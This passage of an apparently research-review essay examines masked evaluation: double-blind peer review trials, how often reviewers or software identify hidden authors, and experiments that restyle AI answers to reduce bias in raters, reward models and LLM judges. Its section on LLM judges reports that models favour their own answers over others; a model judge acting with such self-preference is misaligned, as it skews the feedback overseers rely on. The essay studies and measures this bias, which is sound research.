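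Reviewers may also agree slightly less once names are removed, because a shared preference for known authors can be part of what they agree on. High agreement therefore doesn't prove good judgement. The evidence is mixed. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) summarizes a study of 5,027 papers submitted to a machine learning conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018. Prestige bias fell only a little, and reviewers disagreed significantly more, but the papers and reviewers may also have changed between years. Uchida's randomized study found correlations of 0.26 with names and 0.23 without, and no significant change in disagreement.

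The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI answers. Masking helps more as the number of judges grows, because averaging reduces random noise but not shared bias. Journals don't ask 100 people to review a paper, but a reward model learns from a very large number of comparisons, so a surface cue that does little harm in peer review could do more harm in preference data.

### What each procedure favoured

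Pleskac's reviewers still rated abstracts differently by author gender when names were hidden. Male first authors did slightly better under both procedures, but their advantage was larger with names hidden. Masked reviewers also gave lower ratings to abstracts with more men among the co-authors. When names were visible, reviewers gave higher ratings to abstracts with senior co-authors and to first authors who were doctoral students or research scientists, and lower ratings to Asian first authors than to white ones.

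Reviewers who cannot see names cannot use them to favour men, so either the abstracts differed or reviewers who saw the names had been making an allowance for women. The working paper *Blinded versus unblinded review*, an earlier version of the study, raises the second possibility, noting that masking may stop reviewers from taking account of under-represented groups. Recruiters in the French trial of anonymous résumés may have made a similar allowance.

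The online supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, shows how these differences would have affected the selection of conference talks. If the organizers had used only the ratings from reviewers who saw the names, 19 of the 108 talks would have had Asian first authors, compared with 29 if they had used only the masked ratings. Women would have been first authors of 35 talks with names visible and 39 with names hidden, so masking would have slightly raised their number even though it widened men's average advantage in ratings. Both procedures would have under-represented women, who wrote 46% of all submissions.

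All of these differences are uncertain. When Pleskac and colleagues used conventional significance tests and corrected for the number of comparisons, the procedures no longer differed significantly in first authors' gender, first authors' race or co-authors' seniority. They prefer an analysis that estimates the size of each effect without such a correction. Even so, chance could explain much of a difference of ten Asian first authors between two lists that share only 40% of their abstracts.

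### Does either procedure predict quality better?

Pleskac and colleagues recruited 18 academics and 12 junior researchers to rate the talks at the conference. Neither kind of review predicted the quality of a talk, the number of questions or the size of the audience. But only accepted abstracts became talks, and their ratings were all fairly high. If ratings and talk quality had a correlation of 0.4 across all 530 submissions, the correlation would fall to about 0.2 among the 108 with the highest ratings. According to the supplement's calculations, a sample of that size would have only a 54% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

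Publication is a better test because it covers every submission. At least 276 of the 530 abstracts became articles in peer-reviewed journals, and masked and unmasked review predicted publication about equally well. Pleskac and colleagues conclude that knowing who wrote an abstract improves accuracy too little to justify the risk of favouring some authors.

Uchida's experiment is probably the best test of accuracy so far, and it appears to be the one behind the CEPR article on hiding researchers' names. In 2019 a conference on computational neuroscience received 657 submissions, each with a two-page summary. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see or not see the authors' names, and gave each submission two reviewers from each group. Five years later, she collected the papers' citations and publication records.

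On a ten-point scale, reviewers who saw the names gave students an average of 5.73 and more senior applicants 6.26. Masked reviewers gave them 5.74 and 5.92. As in the NIH experiment, the gap narrowed because the favoured group's scores fell. Applicants from the top 20 institutions kept most of their advantage, which fell from 0.79 points to 0.54, a change not clearly distinguishable from chance. Uchida could not tell whether masking affected the gaps between men and women.

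The conference accepted about 61% of submissions. If the organizers had relied only on masked scores, they would have rejected 30% of the papers they would have accepted with names visible. A lottery would have rejected 39% of those papers. Uchida attributes about 25 of the 30 points to differences between individual reviewers.

Masked and unmasked scores predicted citations equally well. Under both procedures, a paper that ranked 10 percentiles higher by score ranked about 2.6 percentiles higher by citations. Uchida could rule out that masking reduced citations by more than about five per accepted paper. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a well-known name can attract them. That should favour reviewers who see the name, but they predicted citations no better. Reviewers' scores also predicted citations better than the applicants' seniority, institution and gender did.

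Masking did not reduce accuracy, but both procedures predicted citations only weakly. A rank correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in citations.

In 2024 Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference to find out why reviewers who saw the names had favoured some applicants. She asked reviewers to predict each paper's citations, how engaging the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would gain from acceptance. Most of the gap between students and senior applicants came from considerations other than paper quality, mainly the expectation that students would give less engaging talks. Some of the gap came from mistaken beliefs about the papers themselves. None of these beliefs explained much of the preference for top institutions, a result consistent with plain favouritism.

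## How often evaluators identify a hidden source

Trials of masked review compare reviewers who see the authors' names with reviewers who don't. If many masked reviewers work out the names anyway, the two groups differ less than intended. Re-identification, in which an evaluator correctly identifies a hidden source, is therefore a problem both for editors and for anyone interpreting the trials.

### Measured rates

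The same data can give very different identification rates, depending on the denominator. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three 2016 conferences on software and programming languages (ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI) whether they thought they knew who any of a paper's authors were and, if so, to name them. At OOPSLA, 85% of the reviews that contained a guess named at least one author correctly. But only 30% of reviews contained a guess, so 26% of all reviews named an author correctly. For half the papers, at least one reviewer identified an author.

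The relevant figure for interpreting a trial is the share of all masked reviewers who correctly identified the source, because masking failed for them. The table gives this share and, where researchers reported it, the share who guessed. The grant figures come from the redaction experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, who asked reviewers to name the applicant or research group. The *Functional Ecology* figures come from an article by the trial's researchers for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2023). The figures for ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, come from Shah (2023), *The role of author identities in peer review*. A dash means no figure is available.

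| Setting | Thought they knew | Right, of those who thought so | Right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of General Internal Medicine* (McNutt and colleagues, 1990) | – | – | 27% |
| *American Economic Review* (Blank, 1991) | 51% | 90% | 46% |
| Five biomedical journals (Justice, 1998) | – | – | 32% |
| Seven biomedical journals (Cho, 1998) | – | – | 40% |
| *BMJ*, real submissions (van Rooyen, 1998) | – | – | 42% |
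| *BMJ*, paper with planted weaknesses (Godlee, 1998) | – | – | 26% |
| ASE, 2016 | 14% | 72% | 10% |
| OOPSLA, 2016 | 30% | 85% | 26% |
| PLDI, 2016 | 26% | 74% | 19% |
| Redacted NIH grant applications | 28% | 78% | 22% |
| *Functional Ecology*, 2019–2022 | about 60% | about 90% | about 54% |
| ITCS, 2023 | 44% | – | – |

Between a tenth and a little over half of masked reviewers identified an author. The rows are not strictly comparable. Cho's seven journals include the five in Justice's trial, so those two figures overlap. Le Goues and Nakamura counted a guess as right if it named any one of a paper's authors. At *Functional Ecology*, the 90% covers guesses that were "fully or partially correct", so fewer than 54% of reviewers may have known exactly who wrote the paper. At ITCS, nobody checked whether the guesses were right.

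The wording of the question probably affects the results too. The *Functional Ecology* figure includes reviewers who only suspected who the authors were, while the software conferences asked reviewers who thought they knew to give names. The conference question was also optional, so some reviewers may have recognised an author without answering it.

An identification rate also needs to be compared with what reviewers could achieve by guessing. Nakamura and colleagues report that reviewers of redacted applications correctly identified the applicant's race 70% of the time, but two-thirds of the applications came from white scientists, so a reviewer who always guessed "white" would have been right 67% of the time. Redaction worked better than the 70% suggests, since reviewers recognised Black applicants as Black in 58% of reviews of the original applications and 28% of reviews of the redacted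 ones.

### Why the rates differ

In small fields, reviewers can sometimes identify researchers from the work itself. Functional Ecology's *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019), which announced the trial, warned that masking might fail in ecology because researchers are often associated with particular organisms or places. Reviewers later said they had identified authors from combinations of the research location, organism, methods and references. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* makes the same objection to anonymous grant applications. It argues that applicants work in niche areas, which reviewers can recognise from the preliminary data and study design, and that they often cite themselves.

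Masking success varied widely among the biomedical journals. According to preliminary figures in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), masking succeeded for 83% of reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* but only 41% at *Epidemiology*. The success rate was about the same at journals with a long-standing masking policy (62%) as at those without one (61%), so authors and editors do not seem to have become better at masking with practice.

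In fields where people publish drafts online, preprints and talks reveal who wrote a paper. At ITCS, authors could post their papers under their own names. In the 451 reviews that Shah analysed, 24% of reviewers said they knew the authors, for instance from a talk or a preprint, and another 19% said they had a reasonable guess. Shah also cites figures for NeurIPS 2019, a large machine learning conference, where authors had posted a little over half of the submissions on a preprint server. Of those, 21% had been seen by at least one reviewer, which is roughly one in nine of all submissions. At two other leading conferences, more than a third of reviewers admitted searching for their assigned paper online. Preprints mattered less in ecology, where few reviewers in the *Functional Ecology* trial said they had seen a version with names.

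References to the authors' own work are easier to fix than clues from the topic, because an editor can make authors rewrite phrases such as "our earlier work" but can't hide what a paper is about. Among reviews with a guess, reviewers said that the citations had revealed the authors in 37% at OOPSLA and 44% at PLDI. When ASE asked reviewers what had informed their guesses, they most often named the topic (75 responses), followed by an obvious reference to the authors' earlier work, data or code (31).

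Some papers are much easier to recognise than others. At OOPSLA, each paper had a little over three reviews on average, and reviewers correctly identified an author in 26% of reviews. If every paper had been equally recognisable, about 62% of papers would have had at least one reviewer who identified an author. The actual figure was 50%, because correct guesses clustered on the same papers. At PLDI, 13% of papers attracted three or more guesses and accounted for 40% of all guesses. Le Goues and colleagues conclude that anonymizing a few papers better could remove many of the guesses.

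They also report that experts were more likely to guess but no more likely to guess correctly. That is true of those who guessed, but it understates how often experts see through the mask. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all reviews with a correct guess:

| Reviewer's own rating | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14% | 29% | 25% |
| Knowledgeable | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Informed outsider | 4% | 18% | 10% |

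Experts identified an author more often than outsiders at all three conferences, and more than three times as often at ASE. Similarly, in the preliminary biomedical figures, reviewers who failed to identify the authors had less reviewing experience, had published fewer articles and spent less of their time on research. An editor who chooses the best-qualified reviewers therefore also chooses those most likely to recognise the author.

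### Software that names the author

A reviewer can now use software, not just memory, to guess who wrote a paper. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on more than two million manuscripts to identify a paper's author from its text and the names in its bibliography. In sets of papers by up to 2,000 authors, it attributed up to 73% correctly.

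In 2003, Hill and Provost used earlier software to identify who wrote 45% of a set of physics papers from the references alone. The method works because researchers tend to cite themselves. For researchers with at least 100 earlier papers, the figure was 85%.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested two general-purpose language models that anyone could run. Each model received only a paper's title and abstract and the names of five possible authors, including the real one. The more than 12,000 papers appeared in 2024 and 2025, after the models' documented training data ended, so the models could not simply recall the authors. The better model put the right author first 42% of the time and the other about 40%, against 20% for random guessing.

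Gloire and Mitra compare the model's result with that of 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields, who judged five papers each and put the right author first only 11% of the time. They call the difference a nearly fourfold improvement. But random guessing would have scored 20%, and the researchers' 11 right answers out of 100 are about two standard errors below that. Familiar names may have misled the researchers, or the scoring may have counted ties against them. Either way, chance is the better baseline, and the model did about twice as well as chance.

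The models also needed a shortlist that contained the right answer, which a real reviewer would have to supply. Gloire and Mitra acknowledge this when they describe a reviewer with "a few hunches" about the author. However, both models are several generations old, and a current one might do better. Combining the two models' predictions added almost nothing, which suggests that a title and abstract contain only limited information about who wrote them.

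### Prescribed excerpts and free-form work

Blind auditions probably hide identity better than masked peer review does. Goldin and Rouse credit the short prescribed excerpts. Players can't be identified by their choice of music, and a few bars leave little room for personal interpretation. Researchers choose their own topic, method and references, and reviewers say they use these to guess who wrote a paper.

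Gloire and Mitra's experiment roughly tests this argument, because it varied how similar the five candidates were. For each paper, they took the smallest group of candidates that together held half of the model's confidence and checked whether it included the true author. The last column of the table gives the calculated chance that a random group of the same size would include the author.

| The other four candidates | Average size of group | Group includes true author | Random group |
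|---|---|---|---|
| Random authors, unrelated fields | 1.82 | 84% | 36% |
| Experts on the topic, from Semantic Scholar | 1.95 | 62% | 39% |
| Experts on the topic, from OpenAlex | 2.78 | 51% | 56% |

When the candidates came from unrelated fields, the topic was nearly enough to identify the author. The model still did well when the candidates were experts from Semantic Scholar, a research database. Gloire and Mitra consider the OpenAlex candidates the closest match to the true author, and with those the group the model picked was no better than a random one, though its first choice may still have beaten chance. They say that authorship signals persist even among closely matched candidates, but this measure showed none. The model evidently recognized authors mostly by their subject, so recognition becomes hard when all the candidates share one, as it is for an audition jury hearing many players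 perform the same excerpt.

Comparing two AI answers is like judging an audition in that both answers respond to the same prompt, so the topic can't reveal the source. But a musician has to play the notes on the page, while a model chooses which facts to include, their order, and the answer's length and tone. An AI answer therefore gives evaluators more clues to its source than an audition excerpt does, though fewer than a paper.

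Rewriting answers in a neutral style would remove their tone and layout but largely keep the choice and order of facts, because changing those would change the content. Gloire and Mitra believe their models relied on this kind of cue, specifically how researchers frame a problem. Their test can't confirm this because the models read the researchers' original wording, including its style. The closest equivalent to a prescribed audition excerpt would be a prompt that fixes the answer's length and structure, which would limit differences in style before any rewriting.

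Recognising which model wrote an answer would in any case matter only if the rater had a view about that model.

### What recognition does to a trial's result

Suppose that seeing the author's name changes a reviewer's score by an amount E. In a trial, every reviewer who sees the name shows the full effect. Among the masked reviewers, a share r recognise the author and judge as if they had seen the name, so on average the masked group shows an effect of r × E. The trial measures the difference between the groups:

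E − rE = (1 − r)E

The trial would measure 46% of the full effect with the *Functional Ecology* figure of r = 0.54, 78% with the NIH figure and 90% with the ASE figure. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*, a study of the *Finnish Medical Journal* before and after it adopted double-blind review, relies on this reasoning. The study did not record how often reviewers recognised authors, but argues that such cases "could only have diluted the findings".

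The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise all authors equally often, but they don't. In Justice's trial, masking was less likely to succeed when the reviewer was familiar with the author. In the NIH experiment, reviewers named 27% of the randomly chosen white applicants but only 19% of both the Black applicants and the white applicants matched to them. The randomly chosen group had fewer early-career scientists than the other two. Famous authors' names are also likely to raise their ratings, so reviewers most often recognise the authors whose names affect ratings most.

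The earlier example shows how much this matters. Its invented reviewers know half of the authors and give them a 0.5-point bonus. The second and third rows both have an overall recognition rate of 54%.

| Masked reviewers | Bonus, known authors | Bonus, unknown authors | Gap that remains | Effect the trial measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Recognise 54% of both groups | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
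| Recognise 80% of known, 28% of unknown | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The same, and mistake 10% of unknown authors for known ones | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

In the third row, the trial measures a fifth of the effect instead of nearly half. Dividing the result by 0.46 to correct for recognition would give 0.22, still less than half of the true 0.5. If the bias were instead a penalty for obscure authors, whom reviewers seldom recognise, the trial would measure most of it, and the same correction would give too large an estimate.

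The last row adds wrong guesses, which here give some unknown authors a bonus they would not have received if reviewers had seen their names. The gap narrows and masking looks more effective, although those reviewers are still rewarding a reputation. If reviewers mistook unknown authors for known ones more often than they recognised the known ones, the measured effect would exceed the true one. That is unlikely, since wrong guesses appeared in only 4% to 7% of reviews at the three software conferences and in the NIH experiment.

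Le Goues and colleagues recount that committee members at the conferences' meetings several times said they had been certain a colleague had written a paper, and were mistaken. At PLDI, the committee accepted 25% of the papers for which every guess was wrong and 22% of those with a correct guess, but only 7% of those whose authorship nobody tried to guess. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers more readily linked work they admired with researchers they knew. Or believing that a paper came from a respected group may have improved the reviewer's opinion of it. At ASE, acceptance was unrelated to guessing.

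The NIH data are ambiguous in the same way. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution received little NIH funding gave scores about 0.45 points worse on the nine-point scale, even after adjustment for the institution's actual funding. The belief may have worsened the score, but reviewers recorded their guesses after scoring, so a weak application may have led them to assume that the institution received little funding. Software could make wrong guesses more common, since a reviewer who trusted the better model in Gloire and Mitra's test would be wrong 58% of the time.

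Dropping the reviews in which reviewers recognised the authors undoes the randomization. The masked group loses papers by recognisable authors while the unmasked group keeps them, so the comparison is unfair if those authors write better papers. Justice and colleagues dropped these reviews and still found no difference in review quality, and Nakamura and colleagues found that dropping them barely changed their estimates. In the NIH experiment, recognition was a small problem compared with chance. The estimated narrowing of the gap between Black and matched white applicants was 0.12 points, with a 95% interval from a narrowing of 0.29 to a widening of 0.05. Dividing by 0.78 to correct for recognition raises the estimate only to 0.15.

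The formula also treats recognition as all or nothing. In the NIH experiment, reviewers of redacted applications rated their confidence on a five-point scale, averaging 3.3 for the applicant's institution and just over 2 for race. A reviewer with a vague suspicion probably gives a smaller bonus than one who has read the name.

The point at which a reviewer identifies the author may also matter. ITCS showed reviewers the authors' names after they submitted a review and let them revise it. Of the reviewers who had no idea who the authors were before that, 7.5% changed their overall score, compared with 5.5% of those who had known all along. Either the names made little difference or few reviewers wanted to reopen a finished review. If the second explanation is right, a reviewer who recognises the author only at the end of the paper may judge it much like one who never does.

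## Experiments that restyle model answers and measure the judgement again

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how neutral rewriting affects people's judgement of AI answers. Such a test would use questions with known answers. One group of raters would compare pairs of model answers in their original wording, another would compare the same pairs after neutral rewriting, and the researchers would count how often each group chose the right answer. The nearest evidence comes from studies that restyled answers for other reasons and from tests on LLM judges and reward models.

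### Human ratings of "receptive" rewrites

In the closest study with human raters, Isley and colleagues made answers warmer rather than plainer. They chose 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post had a reply saying the poster was in the wrong. People wrote half of the replies and language models wrote the other half. A model then rewrote each reply to be more receptive. It kept the verdict but hedged claims, acknowledged the poster's view, stressed points of agreement and used more positive phrasing.

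Each of the 200 participants read five posts. For each post they saw the original reply and the rewrite side by side, in random order and without labels. They rated the quality of both, then said which one the poster would be more likely to listen to and which author they would rather ask for advice. The table shows the average changes, with 95% intervals in brackets for quality.

| | Human replies | Model replies |
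|---|---|---|
| Increase in receptiveness, in standard deviations of human replies | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| Change in length, in words | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| Gain in quality, on a 7-point scale | 1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | 0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Poster would listen to the rewrite, from −2 to +2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Would rather ask the rewrite's author for advice, from −2 to +2 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Rewriting changed the style of human and model replies by similar amounts, but the gain in quality was more than ten times as large for human replies. Isley and colleagues suggest that this is partly because model replies were already receptive. Before rewriting, they were 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than human replies, and the preference for the rewrite on the "listen" question fell by 0.35 points for each standard deviation of initial receptiveness. That would account for about 0.5 of the 0.76-point difference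 between the groups. But the slope seems to come from a single line fitted to both groups, so it may partly reflect other differences between human and model replies.

The model that rewrote the human replies probably improved their grammar and structure as well as their warmth, and Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have been more fluent. The models also rewrote their own replies, which were presumably just as fluent before. If so, 0.13 is the better estimate of how much readers value warmth, and much of the 1.50 came from better grammar and structure.

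The small effect suggests that neutralizing two model answers so they are equally warm would change few choices, at least in personal advice. People preferred the replies that hedged more, which doesn't fit the idea that the more assertive answer always wins. But those replies also differed in several other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hedging. It also can't show whether style led anyone to a wrong answer, because who was at fault in a family quarrel has no established correct answer.

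There is less evidence on tone or formatting alone. Belem and colleagues showed human annotators pairs of texts that made the same scientific claim, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which sounded more confident, not which was better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured people's preference for structured answers. Neither experiment compared a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one.

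### Cancelling out the rewriter's own style

Unlike the screen in a blind audition, a rewriter makes its own changes to the work. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4o to change one feature of a text and nothing else, but the model nearly always corrected the spelling too. Any study that compares originals with rewrites therefore measures the combined effect of the intended change and any others the rewriter made.

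Reber and colleagues wanted to know how much a reward model's score depends on a particular feature, such as length or a positive tone. Their remedy is to rewrite each answer twice:

1. A language model rewrites an answer that has the feature so that it no longer does.
2. The same language model rewrites the result to put the feature back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers ignore the original.

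effect of the feature = r(feature restored) − r(feature removed)

For an answer that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it, then removes it in a second rewrite. The difference between the two rewrites' scores, averaged over many answers, gives the feature's overall effect. Since both texts have been through the rewriter, any other changes it tends to make should affect both scores equally and cancel out.

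Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. The feature they used, whether a review starts with a vowel, should not matter. They planted spelling errors in 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. The table follows one of these reviews.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
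| First rewrite | "Great to see" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | "It was great" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to text with vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Across the whole set, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

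In another test, they replaced the reward model with a program that rates how positive a review is, and asked whether a review's length affected the rating. They selected 9,374 reviews so that the longer ones were increasingly often positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then suggested that length had a large effect, but the effect estimated with the double rewrite stayed near zero throughout.

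The two methods also differed on real reward models, where simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be largely an artefact of such comparisons.

### When the rewriter's errors do not cancel

The proof that the method works rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the feature. Spelling corrections probably meet both conditions. Rewrites that change how confident an answer sounds may not, because a rewriter may delete a caveat to make an answer sound surer, or invent one to make it sound less sure. The two rewrites would then differ in content as well as tone, and the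 method would count the effect of the content as an effect of tone.

The double rewrite also cancels the rewriter's errors only in the measurement, not in the text. In another of Reber and colleagues' examples, a review mentions a joke played by the writer's girlfriend. The rewriter, asked to make the review start with a vowel, changed her to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite has "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the same false detail, so comparing them is fair, and the reward barely changes, from −5.2 to −5.1. But a rater checking facts in either rewrite would blame the original author for the rewriter's mistake.

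Neutralization uses half of this design. Both answers go through the same rewriter, so a rater never compares a rewritten answer with an untouched one. But the rewriter must also treat right and wrong answers alike, and it may not. If it can detect factual errors, it might correct them as readily as spelling errors. In the Everest example, it might change 100 °C to 70 °C. The rater would then see two right answers, and if they chose the corrected one, the reward model would learn to favour the original wrong answer.

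Researchers could use the full double rewrite to measure how much a surface cue sways human raters, one of the quantities needed for the lens model. They would make two versions of the same answer, one plain and one with its polish restored, and pair each with the same competing answer. Different raters would judge each pair, and the difference between the two versions' win rates would be the effect of polish. Isley and colleagues could have separated warmth from fluency in the same way, by having the model turn each warm rewrite back into a blunt reply and asking participants to compare the two. Cost would not be an obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

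### LLM judges and their own answers

LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives. *Beyond the Surface* therefore asked three other models to judge the same pairs and used their combined choice as a reference. Self-preference is how often the judge chooses its own answers minus how often the reference chooses them.

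Measured against the reference, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers when it compared them with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It chose its own 52.3% of the time, while the reference chose them 54.5% of the time. Without this correction, Qwen would have seemed slightly biased towards itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The reference is also imperfect, as it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

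Self-preference was mostly a problem in small models. Against the same larger opponent, it was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

To see how much of this came from style, the team had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in either an "attractive" or a humorous style. The table gives the judges' self-preference in percentage points before and after the rewriting.

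| Judge | Shared style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

All four figures fell, but the sample had only 500 prompts. If a judge and the reference disagreed on a quarter of them, each figure would have a standard error of about 2 points. Only the 11.5-point fall for the small Llama model is clearly larger than that, and even there more than a third of the bias remained. The researchers suggest that the judges may also be responding to the content of their own answers, since a model may include the same points when writing that it rewards when judging.

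Neither style was neutral, so the experiment suggests that any shared style can reduce the bias. A plain style would probably work as well, but the study did not include one.

Human raters have no answers of their own in the comparison, so this bias does not carry over to them directly. The closest equivalent would be the preference of someone who uses one model every day and has come to like its manner. A shared style might reduce that preference too, but the size of the effect in small language models does not show how large it would be in people.

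### Translation as a change of surface

Translation changes the wording of an answer while keeping its meaning. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used this to test seven LLM judges. They took multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages, and gave each judge one right and one wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. They then swapped the languages. If a judge is more accurate when the right answer is in English, it favours English.

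When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, the result depended on the judge. Aya-Expanse-32B almost always preferred the English answer, and M-Prometheus-14B almost always preferred the one in the question's language.

Earlier research had suggested that LLM judges favour text they find predictable, which is text with low perplexity. Zhou and colleagues checked whether this explained the preference for English. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Making answers equally predictable to a judge would therefore probably not remove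 all of its bias.

A person's preference between languages depends on which ones they read, so these results are weak evidence about human raters. But the design would suit a trial of neutralization. Researchers could take questions with known answers, polish only the right answer in one round and only the wrong answer in the next, and measure raters' accuracy each time. The worked example on hiding cues had to use invented numbers for those two accuracies.

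### Whether a paraphrase keeps what matters

Neutralization also fails if the rewriter removes the reasons for preferring one answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which answer suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains one answer that meets the user's stated needs and one written to ignore them. Ma and colleagues had a model paraphrase every answer, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but not the meaning, and scored the pairs again with six reward models.

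| Reward model | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-1B | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| InternLM2-7B | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| InternLM2-20B | 59.7% | 60.0% |

After paraphrasing, the reward models' average accuracy fell from 63.7% to 63.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about 95% of their advantage over chance. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models respond to meaning rather than stylistic habits.

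The paraphrase test may have used a different setup from the paper's main results, because the same models' accuracies on the original answers differ between the two, by more than 6 points for two models. Ma and colleagues also compare the changes in accuracy with a margin of error of about 3 points, but that margin applies to one subject area. For all 2,830 pairs the margin is nearer 2 points, so the 2.1-point fall for Skywork-V2-3B could be real.

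Style also had little chance to affect the judgements in this test, because the same model had written both answers in every pair. Simple programs given only features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words could identify the better answer at most 65% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim that a paraphrase can preserve the evidence about quality, but it hardly tests whether neutralization removes a misleading advantage.

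This result is more likely than most of the model results to hold for people, because it is partly about the text itself. If a paraphrase still meets the user's needs, a human reader should be able to see that too. But the differences in this dataset were large and deliberate. In many comparisons of AI answers, the right answer differs from the wrong one by a single number or qualification, which a paraphrase could more easily lose.

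### Checking that the meaning survived

Researchers have used several checks on rewritten text, and most of them would miss small changes.

Isley and colleagues used a second model to compare each answer with its rewrite, and it classified 97.9% of verdicts as unchanged. If errors in the two answers in a pair are independent, about 4% of pairs would contain at least one changed verdict, which may be tolerable. But the check counted a softened verdict as the same verdict, so it would miss most changes in certainty, which are much more common. At the error rates Belem and colleagues found for scientific findings, 61% to 87% of pairs of single sentences would contain at least one change in certainty.

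*Beyond the Surface* compared the original and rewritten answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The two sets of embeddings largely overlapped when plotted, which shows that the rewrites were still about the same kinds of things. But changing "may cause" to "causes" would hardly move a point on the plot, even though it makes the claim stronger.

Reber and colleagues compared reward scores for the original answers with scores for the same answers after two rewrites. If the rewriter changed only the intended feature, the two sets of scores should match. A shift means that something else changed, but the test misses changes that don't affect the reward model's score, such as the one involving the girlfriend.

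Human readers can check a rewrite more directly. In *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), annotators compared an original sentence with its rewrite and separately scored how well the style had changed and how well the rest of the meaning had survived. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) also separates the two questions, and hides from annotators which system wrote which version. Separate scores are sensible because a reader who likes a rewrite might otherwise assume that it is accurate. People also seem to agree fairly well about content. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators agreed more about which text answered the prompt better (an agreement ratio of 0.779) than about which one had the right style.

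To check a neutralized answer, a person or a strong model should probably compare each claim in the rewrite, including its hedges, with the original. Developers could discard any pair that fails, but answers with many qualifications would fail more often, so raters would see fewer of them.

Isley and colleagues' experiments suggest that instructing a model to answer plainly is riskier than rewriting its answers afterwards. They measured whether a model blames a person less when that person tells the story than when a neutral narrator does. On their scale, 0.5 means no difference, and higher values mean that the model favours the teller. They then made the models' replies more receptive, either by instructing the model before it answered or by having it rewrite its answer afterwards.

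| Model | Ordinary answer | Told to be receptive | Answered first, then rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Instructing the models to be receptive changed what they concluded, whereas rewriting a finished answer barely changed its conclusion. An instruction to be receptive invites agreement more than an instruction to be plain would, but asking for a neutral style could also change the conclusions. It therefore seems safer to settle the content before changing the style.

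### Whether the source stays recognisable

Just as masked reviewers sometimes recognise an author, a rater might still be able to tell which model wrote an answer after rewriting.

Software can identify very accurately which model wrote an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on new ones. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set. Random guessing among the five models would be right 20% of the time.

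| What the classifier read | Correct source |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97% |
| The words alone, in random order | 89% |
| Only the formatting, with the words blanked out | 73% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o mini | 91% |
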